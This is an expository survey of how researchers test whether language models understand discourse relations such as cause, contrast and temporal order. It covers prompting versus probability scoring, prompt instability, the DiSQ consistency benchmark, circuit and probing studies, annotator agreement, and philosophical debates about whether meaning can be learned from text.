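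Hu and Levy compared prompting with measuring probabilities directly, using three Flan-T5 models and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. In one test, the models had to prefer "The archer released the arrow" to "The archer released the interview". In others, they predicted the last word of a sentence or judged grammar. Measuring probabilities nearly always gave results at least as good as prompting. The further a question was from predicting the next word, the less the models' answers matched their probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that failure on this kind of prompt can't prove that a model lacks the knowledge being tested.

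They didn't test discourse relations, and all six models are old. The ExpliCa results support the argument for small models, but not for the largest model compared.

Probabilities avoid unreadable replies and unfamiliar label names, and they don't vary with random sampling. But they can mislead in other ways. Suppose that after "Max fell," a model gives "so" a probability of 0.05 and "because" 0.01, simply because "so" is more common in that position. It then gives "John pushed him" a probability of 0.001 after "so" and 0.004 after "because". Multiplying the two steps gives:

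- with "so": 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- with "because": 0.01 × 0.004 = 0.00004

A test that compares whole sentences would record "so" as the model's choice, although the second clause fits "because" four times better. Comparing only the second clause would fix this case. In general, the two versions should differ only in what the test measures.

Some abilities don't show up in sentence probabilities. For example, a reasoning model may reach the right answer only after writing out several steps. Hu and Levy themselves recommend prompting for open-ended answers and for questions that are hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities.

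Many of the strongest models are also closed, which means they run on a company's servers and researchers see only what the company's interface returns. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide word probabilities for its chat models. Two days before a conference accepted their paper in 2023, OpenAI also stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary words from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Hu and Levy don't discuss the company's reasons, but one may be that detailed probabilities would help competitors copy a model.

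### Ten prompts, four models, two runs

Turk, Kaspar and Kosseim (2025), in *On the Influence of Discourse Relations in Persuasive Texts*, measured how stable such tests are. They used 126 examples from the Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0 annotation manual, covering 22 second-level senses, and ten prompts that ranged from a bare list of labels to step-by-step instructions with definitions and examples. They ran every prompt twice on each of four models. The table gives averages over all ten prompts.

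| Model | Macro-F1 | Same answer in both runs | Invalid labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.35 | 79.9% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.31 | 90.9% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.30 | 85.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 71.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-4o changed its answer on 29% of items when given the same prompt again. There are fewer than six items per label on average, so small gaps in this table are weak evidence of real differences.

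The researchers then combined the nine best model-prompt pairs and kept only the answers that enough of them agreed on. Macro-F1 was 0.45 when at least five had to agree and 0.74 when all nine did. An answer is evidently more likely to be right when different prompts and models agree on it. The figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the nine pairs using the same 126 items. Items on which all nine agree are also likely to be the easier ones.

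Studies of other tasks also find that prompts and repeated runs matter. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a comparison of 20 models on 39 tasks in which the ranking often reversed between prompts with the same meaning. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changes with the test conditions, especially when the evaluation is small. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) collected 100 answers to each of ten prompts from 12 models, and 10% to 34% of the variation was between answers from the same model to the same prompt. That share may be lower for discourse relations, because choosing a label allows less variety than creative writing.

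### What a fair test would report

A single zero-shot score is most safely read as a lower bound on how well the model can do on that test, since another wording might do better. Surface cues or questions seen in training can also raise a score, so it is not a lower bound on understanding. The bound is more informative after attempts to beat it, as with GPT-4's 37% on implicit relations, which three other prompts failed to improve on.

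A fair report would include:

- The exact model version, the date, the settings and the full text of every prompt.
- Results for several wordings, with the average and the range. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), a study of relations between named entities, each item gets one of ten templates at random, so no single wording decides the score. Running every template on every item costs more but also shows how far apart the templates are.
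- How the researchers chose the wordings and examples. Trying ten prompts on the test items and reporting the best one overstates what the model would do on new items, so the choice should use separate data.
- Several runs of each prompt, with a margin of error. A model that gets 35% of 126 items right has a margin of about eight points either way, which is too wide to separate most prompts.
- Results with the answer options in different orders. Hu and Levy asked their two-option questions both ways round and averaged the results.
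- The number of unusable replies, and the score with and without them. Researchers should also say what they did about these replies. For *Multi-Lingual Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Multi-Label Hierarchical Learning*, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick again up to five times when a reply broke the format.
- Simple baselines, such as always giving the most common label or linking each message to the one before, next to a trained system and human agreement.
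- A comparison based on probabilities, for models that allow it.

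## Do models answer consistently, and what do their internals show?

Language models often answer one question about a relation correctly and then contradict that answer when the question changes. On the main test of consistency on discourse relations, published in 2024, GPT-4 reached 41% of the ideal score. Studies have found information about discourse relations in models' internal activity, but that doesn't prove the models use it.

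A single correct label is weak evidence of understanding because a model can arrive at it in other ways. Suppose a buyer says of some sellers, "They keep changing their prices", and then, "It's very frustrating". A model may label the relation Contingency because it understood that the price changes cause the frustration, but it may also have guessed, or learned that complaints about feelings tend to follow their causes. Further questions help distinguish these cases. Someone who understood the buyer will deny that the two statements contrast and agree that the frustration results from the price changes.

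### Three kinds of question about one pair of sentences

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a test called DiSQ in *Discursive Socratic Questioning*. It asks true-or-false questions about 1,026 implicit relations from the test sections of the Penn Discourse Treebank. The model sees both arguments but not the name of the relation.

| Type | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Is "they keep changing their prices" the reason for "it's very frustrating"? | True |
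| Counterfactual | Is "they keep changing their prices" contrasted with "it's very frustrating"? | False |
| Converse | Is "it's very frustrating" the result of "they keep changing their prices"? | The same as for the targeted question |

In the researchers' illustration, a model answers True, True and False. The first answer correctly identifies a cause, the second wrongly identifies a contrast, and the third contradicts the first by rejecting the cause.

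An argument can contain several events, and not all of them carry the relation. For example, the buyer also says "I want to buy", which isn't why the situation is frustrating. Miao and colleagues used a program to split the arguments into events and had LLaMA2-13B pick the event pairs that carried the relation. Two graduate students checked a sample of 61 pairs and confirmed about 95% of those LLaMA2 picked. The students agreed on only 85% of the sample, so some of the questions have debatable answers.

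Each event pair has one targeted question and five counterfactual ones, and each of these six has a converse. That makes 12 questions per pair and 22,380 in all.

### Why guessing scores 0.125

The DiSQ score multiplies three shares:

score = targeted × counterfactual × consistency

The score multiplies the share of targeted questions the model gets right, the share of counterfactual questions it gets right, and its consistency. Consistency is how often the model gives the same answer to a question and its converse, whether or not that answer is right. A model that guesses at random between two answers gets 0.5 on all three measures, so its score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

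Because the three measures are multiplied, one low value pulls down the whole score. A model that always answers True gets every targeted question right and never contradicts itself, but it scores 0 because it gets every counterfactual question wrong. A model that ignores the text and answers True 90% of the time scores about 0.07 (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.82). A score below 0.125 may therefore come from favoring one answer rather than from getting the relations backwards.

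Multiplying also makes decent results look poor. A model with about 75% on each part would score 0.42, close to GPT-4's 0.414.

### What the models scored

Miao and colleagues used no worked examples in their prompts. They tried up to four versions of the prompt and reported each model's best result, which slightly favors the models. They also tested the models on TED talks. To save money, they ran the GPT models (both June 2023 versions) on only 200 relations from the treebank and 100 from the talks.

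| Model | Penn Discourse Treebank | TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.414 | 0.528 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.325 | 0.355 |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 0.253 | 0.252 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.206 | 0.258 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.098 | 0.028 |
| Guessing | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Vicuna, a LLaMA2 model trained further on conversations between users and GPT models, beat GPT-3.5 on both sets. Meta's chat training also raised LLaMA2's score well above chance. Rewording the questions barely changed the ranking of the open models.

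GPT-4 did best on relations between an earlier and a later event (0.692) and on examples (0.659), and it scored 0.053 on concession. It scored 0 on simultaneous events, but that score is based on about two pairs of sentences, and it scored 0.592 on the same relation in the TED talks.

All ten models scored lower when the text gave the effect before the cause. GPT-4 scored 0.119 on these items, about the same as guessing, and 0.351 when the cause came first. The wording of the questions is unlikely to explain this gap, because both sets of items include the converse questions and so ask about both reasons and results. The eight open models also did better when the text mentioned the earlier event first, which is consistent with newer models' trouble with flashbacks.

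Some of the expected answers are too strict. When one argument gives more detail about the other, the test counts calling them equivalent as wrong, although a detailed restatement can be nearly equivalent. The researchers also don't report how people would score on the full test.

### Adding connectives, context and earlier answers

The researchers gave three open models more help by inserting the connective that the treebank's annotators had supplied or by showing the whole paragraph around the two arguments.

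| Model | No help | With connective | With paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 0.253 | 0.273 | 0.311 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.325 | 0.396 | 0.369 |
| Wizard-Code 13B | 0.225 | 0.264 | 0.253 |

When the text contained a connective such as "because", Vicuna's score came close to GPT-4's score without one. But the gains were modest, and all three models remained far from the ideal score of 1 even with connectives.

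The paragraph helped LLaMA2-13B-Chat on both targeted and counterfactual questions. With the paragraph, Wizard-Code, a model trained for programming, got more targeted questions right (46% instead of 33%) but fewer counterfactual ones (67% instead of 80%). It answered True more often to both, so its higher score on targeted questions does not clearly mean better understanding.

In the last experiment, the models saw their own answer to a question before they answered its converse. Consistency rose from 82.8% to 88.7% for Vicuna and from 81.6% to 99.8% for Wizard-Code. Miao and colleagues credit Wizard-Code's training on code with improving its logic. A simpler possible explanation is that it repeated its previous answers. A question and its converse always have the same correct answer, so a model that always did this would be perfectly consistent.

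LLaMA2-13B-Chat's consistency fell from 78.6% to 70.1%. It was 98.6% consistent when both questions used "at the same time", but only 26.5% when "before" changed to "after". That is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model often seems to have reversed its answer because the word was reversed. Kim and Hwang used opposite questions to reduce similar contradictions.

Researchers can count contradictions in a model's answers without knowing the right answers. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) draws an arrow between two events each time a model answers that one came before the other. It then puts the events in a single order and measures the share of arrows that contradict this order.

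Contradictions about causes are harder to judge. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) reports that models still called about half of cause-effect pairs causal after the researchers swapped the cause and the effect. Some of those answers may be right. Warming melts sea ice, for example, and the loss of sea ice adds to warming. The models also saw each pair without context.

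### Finding a circuit in GPT-2

Testing a model with questions doesn't show how it arrives at its answers. To study that, Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, looked for the connections inside a model that make it respond to a discourse relation. The model consists of layers of attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and other blocks that process this information. A circuit is a small set of connections between these parts that is enough to produce a particular behavior.

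In one task, a model reads the start of a sentence and chooses between two endings. The right ending is "he goes to the canteen" after "Bob is hungry, so" and "the canteen is closed" after "Bob is hungry, but". The two versions form a minimal contrast pair because they differ in one word and have opposite answers. Any difference in the model's internal activity must start with that word.

The researchers used a method called activation patching, which works like this:

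1. Run the model on the "so" version and save its internal activity.
2. Run it on the "but" version, where it should prefer the closed canteen.
3. Run the "but" version again, but replace the activity on one connection with the saved activity from the "so" version.
4. Check how far the model's preference moves back toward Bob going to the canteen.

If L measures how strongly the model prefers one ending to the other, the effect of a connection e is:

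g(e) = L("but" version with e replaced) − L("but" version)

A large effect means the connection helps the model distinguish "so" from "but". Testing every connection separately would take too long, so Miao and Kan used an approximation that was about a thousand times faster.

The experiments used GPT-2 medium, a model from 2019, and covered 13 relations from the Penn Discourse Treebank. Replacing the activity on about 200 connections, or 0.2% of the total, restored about 90% of the full model's preference for the original ending. Replacing it on the same number of random connections restored almost none. A circuit from an unrelated task, working out who receives a beer in a short story, restored only about 50%.

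The circuits also worked on texts annotated under other frameworks, which name and define the relations differently. With about 200 connections, they did nearly as well as circuits found in the new texts. They were weakest on the STAC game chats, where they reached only 50% with 100 connections. One difficult example was the message "yay!!!!!", followed by the explanation "I don't care who wins now".

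Circuits for different relations shared 80 to 120 of their 200 strongest connections. In the lower layers, the connections overlapped with circuits for simpler features of language, such as synonyms and negation. Connections found only in the discourse circuits appeared in the higher layers.

### What the circuits leave open

GPT-2 medium could not do the task at first. After some training in the format of the question, it was right 46% of the time on the original sentences and 58% on the altered ones, where guessing gives 50%. Miao and Kan then trained it on similar items until it reached 80% before looking for circuits. Their findings may therefore partly reflect that training, and they are not evidence of what a model can do zero-shot. Their results for GPT-2 large were similar, but that is also an old model trained on the task.

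Every item in the task also contains a connective that marks the relation. The circuits therefore show how the model responds to "so" or "but", not how it would infer a relation that the writer left unstated.

The endings may contain clues too. GPT-4o-mini wrote the alternative endings and was told to make the relation as obvious as possible and to use negation or a contrastive signal where the connective called for a contrast. A model could then match "but" with a negative-sounding ending without working out why a closed canteen matters to someone who is hungry. Endings that one researcher wrote by hand gave similar results, but there were only 65.

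One small experiment did use sentences without connectives. Miao and Kan disrupted different circuits in GPT-2 as it processed 100 pairs of sentences about different social groups, such as a young artist painting and a senior man updating his weather journal. Disrupting the circuits for contrast changed the model's output most, which suggests that it tended to treat the pairs as contrasts.

### Reading relations from attention scores

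Researchers can study many more models with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a label from a model's internal activity. Training a probe leaves the model unchanged. If the probe does well on new items, the activity contains information related to the label.

In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 23 models with about 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. They used a benchmark of 224,281 discourse relations in 13 languages and converted the labels from its four annotation frameworks to a common set of 17.

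The probes used attention scores, which measure how much a model draws on each earlier word as it processes a later one. Their only input was three numbers per attention head: the highest score within the first argument, the highest within the second, and the highest between the two.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the datasets. DisCoDisCo is a trained classifier that the researchers used for comparison.

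| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on Aya-23-35B | 58.2% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-72B | 56.9% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 70B | 56.1% |
| Probe on Llama 3.2 3B | 49.1% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 0.5B | 42.0% |
| DisCoDisCo, one classifier for all datasets | 47.9% |
| DisCoDisCo, a separate classifier for each dataset | 65.7% |

Probes generally did better on larger models, but the range of languages in a model's training also mattered. Probes on Aya-23, which Cohere trained on many languages, did better than probes on models twice its size. The best probe beat the single trained classifier but not the separate classifiers.

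A probe trained on all the languages usually matched or beat one trained only on the language being tested, with a gain of 6.9 points for Turkish. For Aya-23-35B, a probe trained only on English still got 49% right in Spanish and 48.2% in Portuguese. The model therefore seems to represent some relations similarly in different languages.

Eichin and colleagues also trained a separate probe on each layer of Aya-23-35B. Accuracy rose quickly in the early layers and leveled off around layers 10 to 15. In later layers it fell slightly for most European languages and by almost half for Turkish and Thai. The researchers conclude that the languages' representations are most alike in the middle layers.

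The probes performed worst on Explanation and Evaluation. They also labeled most similarities as oppositions, partly because some of the original datasets don't separate the two.

The averages mix explicit and implicit relations, and the Thai data contains only explicit ones, so much of the accuracy may come from the model responding to connectives. The datasets also differ in language, genre and label mix, so a probe could score higher by detecting the kind of text.

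### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

A probe can score well by memorizing which words go with which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes. Researchers check for this with a control task, in which they give words random labels and train the probe again. If the probe does almost as well on the random labels, its original score is weak evidence about the model. Eichin and colleagues compared their probes with each other and with DisCoDisCo, but not with a control of this kind.

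Even when the information is in the model, it may not affect the answer. Handwriting can reveal that someone is left-handed, but being left-handed doesn't affect what they write. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to alter or remove it and see whether the answer changes.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a probe that reads whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct treats a statement as true. They broke the model's activity into thousands of features and removed some of those the probe relied on most. Removing features that also strongly affected the model's output flipped up to 27% of its true-or-false answers. Removing features that were important only to the probe flipped about 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

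*Causal Tongue-Tie* gives an example closer to causal relations, using 80 questions set in worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. For eight models, a probe found the answer that fit the text at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. The researchers trained the probe only on questions that agree with common sense, and a control probe trained on shuffled labels did much worse.

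They then tested whether the model uses the signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing it almost erased the difference between the model's responses to a causal question and to the same question with cause and effect swapped. But strengthening the signal did not reliably change the model's yes-or-no answer. Copying in all the activity at one late layer from a similar commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, though this may partly have copied the other question's answer. The model seems to use the signal, but the signal alone doesn't determine its answers.

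*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (July 2026) traces judgments about the order of events in two Llama 3 models to a single attention head. This head stores a kind of time stamp as the model reads and retrieves it when the model has to say what came first. Shuffling blocks of sentences barely affected accuracy, so the models did not need a coherent story to do the task, and the mechanism may have little to do with understanding one. The time stamp would help a model remember the order in which it read about events, which in a flashback is not the order in which they happened. The paper does not establish how the mechanism affects harder tasks, such as reasoning about causes in a story.

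## Do the scores measure understanding?

Every score in these tests measures how often a model gives the same answer as the annotators. Many relations allow more than one sensible label, so a model can understand the text and still disagree with them. A model can also match their answers without understanding the text, by learning which labels they tend to choose.

### How often do annotators agree?

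Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for lucky matches. If pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Two experts labeled the Wikipedia passages in *DiscoGeM* (Scholman, Dong and colleagues, 2022) and agreed on 60% of them. Their κ was 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 27% agreement.

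The table gives κ for the main datasets. Li and Carenini collected the figures for TimeBank-Dense, TDD-Man, STAC and Molweni, and the MATRES figure comes from a pilot by Ning and colleagues.

| Dataset | What the annotators decided | κ |
|---|---|---|
| MATRES | Which of two events started first | 0.84 |
| TDD-Man | Order of two distant events | 0.69 |
| TimeBank-Dense | Order of two nearby events | 0.56 to 0.64 |
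| STAC | Which messages are linked | 0.72 |
| STAC | Relation for each link | 0.58 |
| Molweni | Which messages are linked | 0.91 |
| Molweni | Relation for each link | 0.56 |
| DiscoGeM, Wikipedia passages | Implicit relation | 0.45 |

Agreement is less of a problem on the causal datasets, since people get nearly all COPA questions right.

Li and Carenini use these figures as a stand-in for human scores because nobody has given people the same test as the models, but the figures are an imperfect ceiling. A third annotator settled the final labels after the two DiscoGeM experts finished. One expert matched the final labels on 88% of items and the other on 97%, counting any shared label as a match. So a careful person could score well above 60%, although these two had an advantage because the final labels came from their own.

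Low agreement can come from the question rather than the text. Ning and colleagues point out that people easily follow news articles whose events they can't put in order. One of their examples says that service industries added jobs, although economists had expected the Asian crisis to hit them hardest. A reader can understand this sentence without being able to say whether the hit came before or after the gains. Someone could place it before, because that was the forecast, or after, because it had not happened yet.

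People find it harder to judge when events end than when they start. When Ning and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two events started first, 50% passed the qualifying test, and the workers' accuracy was 67%. When they asked which ended first, only 11% passed, and accuracy was 37%. Annotator agreement on the original TimeBank was only about 55%, which *TIMELINE* (2023) attributes partly to guidelines that didn't specify which events to pair up.

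Nobody knows how closely people can agree on the order of events. In *NarrativeTime* (2019), annotators placed 474 events from fiction on a timeline, and their agreement over all 11,709 pairs of events was κ = 0.58. The paper notes that two people with different backgrounds will always read some passages differently.

### When more than one answer is right

Even careful readers sometimes disagree, because two relations can hold at once. In *Filling in the Blanks in Understanding Discourse Adverbials*, Rohde, Dickinson and colleagues (2016) showed 969 passages from the *New York Times* to 28 people. Each passage had a gap before an adverbial such as "instead" or "after all", and participants chose the word that best expressed the connection, such as "because", "but" or "so".

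In one passage, a toll-taker at the George Washington Bridge charges a driver $24 for a truck and trailer, and the text continues after a gap with "after all it was New York". Fifteen people put "because" in the gap and 11 put "but". "Because" fits, since being in New York explains the high price. "But" fits too, since the price is surprising until the reader remembers where the bridge is.

People can also choose different words for the same relation. In another passage, a speaker says that fund-raising has to be highly organized, "otherwise it's total chaos". Seventeen people chose "or" and 11 chose "because", and both words present the chaos as the reason for being organized. In a third passage, people attached a sentence to different parts of the text. Griffey denies that his leg is shaking, everyone laughs, and the next sentence is "indeed his right foot was shaking". Thirteen people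 chose "because", which explains the laughter, and 11 chose "but", which contradicts the denial.

In a 2018 follow-up, *Discourse Coherence*, Rohde, Johnson and colleagues found that people reliably choose both "but" and "so" for some passages, and that neither naivety nor bias explains this.

DiscoGeM collects ten answers for each relation to record how much they vary. When Scholman and colleagues counted every sense that at least 20% of the workers had chosen, only 20% of the relations had a single sense, and the average was 2.2 senses. Experts also gave 69% of the Wikipedia passages more than one final label.

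A speaker in the European Parliament says that 80% of the EU's inhabitants live in cities, and then that most jobs, companies and centers of education are in cities. Five workers read the second statement as a result of the first, and four read it as a further fact about cities (Conjunction). A test that keeps only the most popular answer would give a model that chose Conjunction a zero, the same score as a model that chose Contrast.

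People seem to agree more when several senses are allowed. The crowd's most popular sense matched the experts' label on 67% of the Wikipedia passages, and the full set of common senses included it on 85%. Part of that gain is automatic, because a longer list is more likely to contain a match. But Yung, Anuranjana and colleagues (2022), in *Label distributions help implicit discourse relation classification*, found that senses occur together in DiscoGeM systematically and in ways typical of each genre.

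### Scoring the whole spread of answers

If single labels were the main reason for models' low scores, comparing their answers with the full range of labels people gave should raise those scores considerably. *Multi-Lingual Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Multi-Label Hierarchical Learning* (Costa and Kosseim, 2025) tested this on DiscoGeM 2.0, which has 13,063 implicit relations in English, German, French and Czech, each labeled by at least ten people.

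They trained small models to predict what share of the annotators would choose each sense. They also asked GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick for probabilities over their list of 28 connectives, but the prompt included five worked examples, so these results are not zero-shot.

The score is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the predicted and actual shares. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have no sense in common. The table gives the averages for the 17 second-level senses.

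| Language | Small trained model | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.477 | 0.551 | 0.634 |
| German | 0.566 | 0.644 | 0.732 |
| French | 0.553 | 0.611 | 0.667 |
| Czech | 0.555 | 0.820 | 0.864 |

The trained models did better in every language, so strict marking can't be the whole explanation. Unfamiliar label names can't be either, because the prompt used connectives. In English the gap was fairly small, and it was smaller still on the four top-level classes, where the trained model scored 0.331 and GPT-4o scored 0.368.

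This test also requires predicting how a group of people will split, which ordinary readers never have to do. If a reader confidently gives a single answer and half of the annotators chose it, the distance for that item is 0.56, however the other half voted. GPT-4o's English average of 0.551 is therefore about what a sensible reader would get by always giving one answer that half the annotators shared. Costa and Kosseim did not measure how individual people would score.

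### Do trained models understand more?

The English model in that comparison has about 125 million parameters. Costa and Kosseim put GPT-4o at roughly 200 billion, though OpenAI has not published its size. Small trained models often outperform zero-shot models. In Li and Carenini's tests on relations in the style of the Penn Discourse Treebank, a trained system with fewer than 4 billion parameters scored 79.0%, while GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, scored 47.4% without training on the task.

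It would be strange if the smaller model understood English better. The alternative is that training taught it the annotators' conventions.

Li and Carenini's tests of the word "otherwise" show how much labeling conventions can matter. English speakers understand both "We have to operate immediately. Otherwise, she will die" and "I like you too. Otherwise, we wouldn't be friends." But few would guess that the first is called Argumentation, because the bad outcome is a reason to follow the advice, and the second Consequence. GPT-5-mini chose among four such labels for 294 sentences.

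| What the prompt explained | GPT-5-mini's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label names only | 35.5% |
| Names and definitions | 43.9% |
| Names, definitions and one example of each | 71.8% |

The sentences were the same each time, so about half of the final score came from learning what the labels meant. In a study that used only the label names, the model would have looked barely better than guessing, which scores 25%.

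The annotation method also shapes the labels that trained models learn from. The German, French and Czech items in DiscoGeM 2.0 are versions of passages in the English set, but the share labeled Conjunction is 22% in English, 10% in German, 8% in Czech and 5% in French. Purpose makes up 7% of the German labels and almost none of the English ones. The English set is larger, and translation can change a relation, but differences this large probably also reflect the different connective lists and groups of annotators.

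Two findings suggest that trained models rely on such conventions. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) describes 1,200 relations that people annotated in two ways, by inserting connectives and by writing questions and answers. Each method identified some relations better than others, and classifiers transferred less well between methods than between subject areas. Scholman and colleagues also cite evidence that trained systems do much worse on a different kind of text, although real differences in language could cause this too.

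Conventions don't explain all the errors. Li and Carenini found that GPT-5-mini could usually tell whether one event came before or after another but did badly when events overlapped or one contained the other. It rarely chose overlap or containment on TimeBank-Dense and chose them too often on TDD-Man. In most stories, whether something happened before or during another event is a matter of fact, so these errors are more likely to be real misreadings. The trained systems still score far higher on both datasets, and nobody has worked out how much of that lead comes from better reading.

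Several experiments could test whether the scores measure understanding. One is to train a model on one set of labels and test it on the same passages with labels from another scheme. If its lead over a prompted model disappears, the lead came from the labeling scheme. Another is to change the events while keeping most of the words, as *CausalFlip* does, and see whether the trained model changes its answer. A third is to give the prompted model the information the annotators had. For example, adding annotated dialogues to the prompt helped GPT-5.5 a lot on the Japanese *Minecraft* data.

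Researchers could also ask people to compare the model's answer with the gold label without telling them which is which. Good candidates for this test are the 665 event pairs in Sakhawat and colleagues' study where most models agreed on an answer that differed from the gold label. In 182 of these pairs, the gold label is that one event ended exactly when the next began, while the models mostly answered "before". That label is suspect because it causes every logical contradiction in the dataset. In the 32 passages with contradictions, a model loses points for giving the logically required answer. But when Sakhawat and colleagues merged the suspect label into "before", DeepSeek's macro-F1 rose only from 0.270 to 0.283, so this kind of doubtful label accounts for very little of the low score on this dataset.

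High scores from prompted models need similar checks, since word cues and familiar questions may have helped them on COPA.

### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

Some researchers wouldn't accept even a perfect score on a flawless test as evidence of understanding, because they doubt that a system can learn what words mean from text alone. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case for this view in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning because it has no access to what speakers intend to convey.

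They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is very good at spotting patterns taps the cable, learns what kind of reply usually follows each message, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. Then the other speaker, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never connected "bear" or "stick" to anything in the world, so it can't help.

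Most results in this field can't settle the octopus argument. A high COPA score doesn't refute it, because the octopus could also learn from messages that heavy objects break toes. A low score on the Penn Discourse Treebank doesn't support it, because the labels may be the problem. Results on new situations are more relevant, because the octopus fails on those. GPT-4o did far better than chance on the ExpliCa sentence pairs, which the researchers wrote themselves, while smaller open models scored at chance on "although" in sentences about invented things. The first result is some evidence against the argument and the second fits it, but the argument concerns what systems can learn in principle, so its defenders could accept either one.

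Bender and Koller's argument also applies less clearly to today's chat models, which have learned from human ratings as well as text, and in some cases from images. They accept that a system can learn some meaning from text paired with other information, such as labels marking whether one sentence follows from another. By that standard, a small model trained on labeled discourse relations has had more than form to learn from, although it has learned to connect the sentences only to a list of labels.

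Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that reference to the world is only part of meaning, since people understand many words that refer to nothing that exists. On their view, a concept gets its meaning mainly from how it relates to other concepts in the mind. Whether a language model has meanings in this sense depends on how its internal states relate to one another, and can't be determined just from the fact that it learned from text.

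This view suits words like "before" and "because", which don't name objects. Much of what people know about "before" is how it connects to other ideas. For example, if A came before B, then B came after A, and a cause doesn't come after its effect. Consistency tests are therefore much more direct evidence of understanding than a single correct label. In Sakhawat and colleagues' tests, only 0.9% of DeepSeek's answers contradicted what followed from two of its other answers, compared with 21.3% for Qwen3.7-Flash. Studies of models' internals are even more direct evidence, such as one finding that a probe trained on English also worked on Spanish.

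But a system that swapped "before" and "after" everywhere would still give answers consistent with each other, because the rules for ordering events work just as well in reverse. Comparing its answers with the stories it reads, where the push comes before the fall, would reveal the mistake. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that a richer set of concepts would rule out the swap, since people remember the past and plan for the future. Either way, consistency alone is not enough, since DeepSeek's timelines were consistent but often wrong.

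On a third view, understanding comes in degrees and shows in behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a version of this view in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), arguing that a system has beliefs to the extent that assuming it has them reliably predicts its behavior. Scores bear most directly on this view, provided the tests rule out shortcuts. Models' ability is uneven, with higher scores on simple before-and-after order than on flashbacks or overlaps. On TDD-Man, removing the sentences between two distant events lowered models' scores by 2 to 9 points, so the models were using at least some of the text.

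The usual objection is that a system can behave as if it understands when it doesn't. Ned Block pointed out in 1981 that a machine could pass a conversation test by looking up stored replies to everything a person might say. No real model could store that much, but a model that had memorized a benchmark would pass it in the same way. High scores on questions written after a model was trained, or on pairs of questions that differ by one important word, are therefore better evidence of understanding than another high score on COPA.
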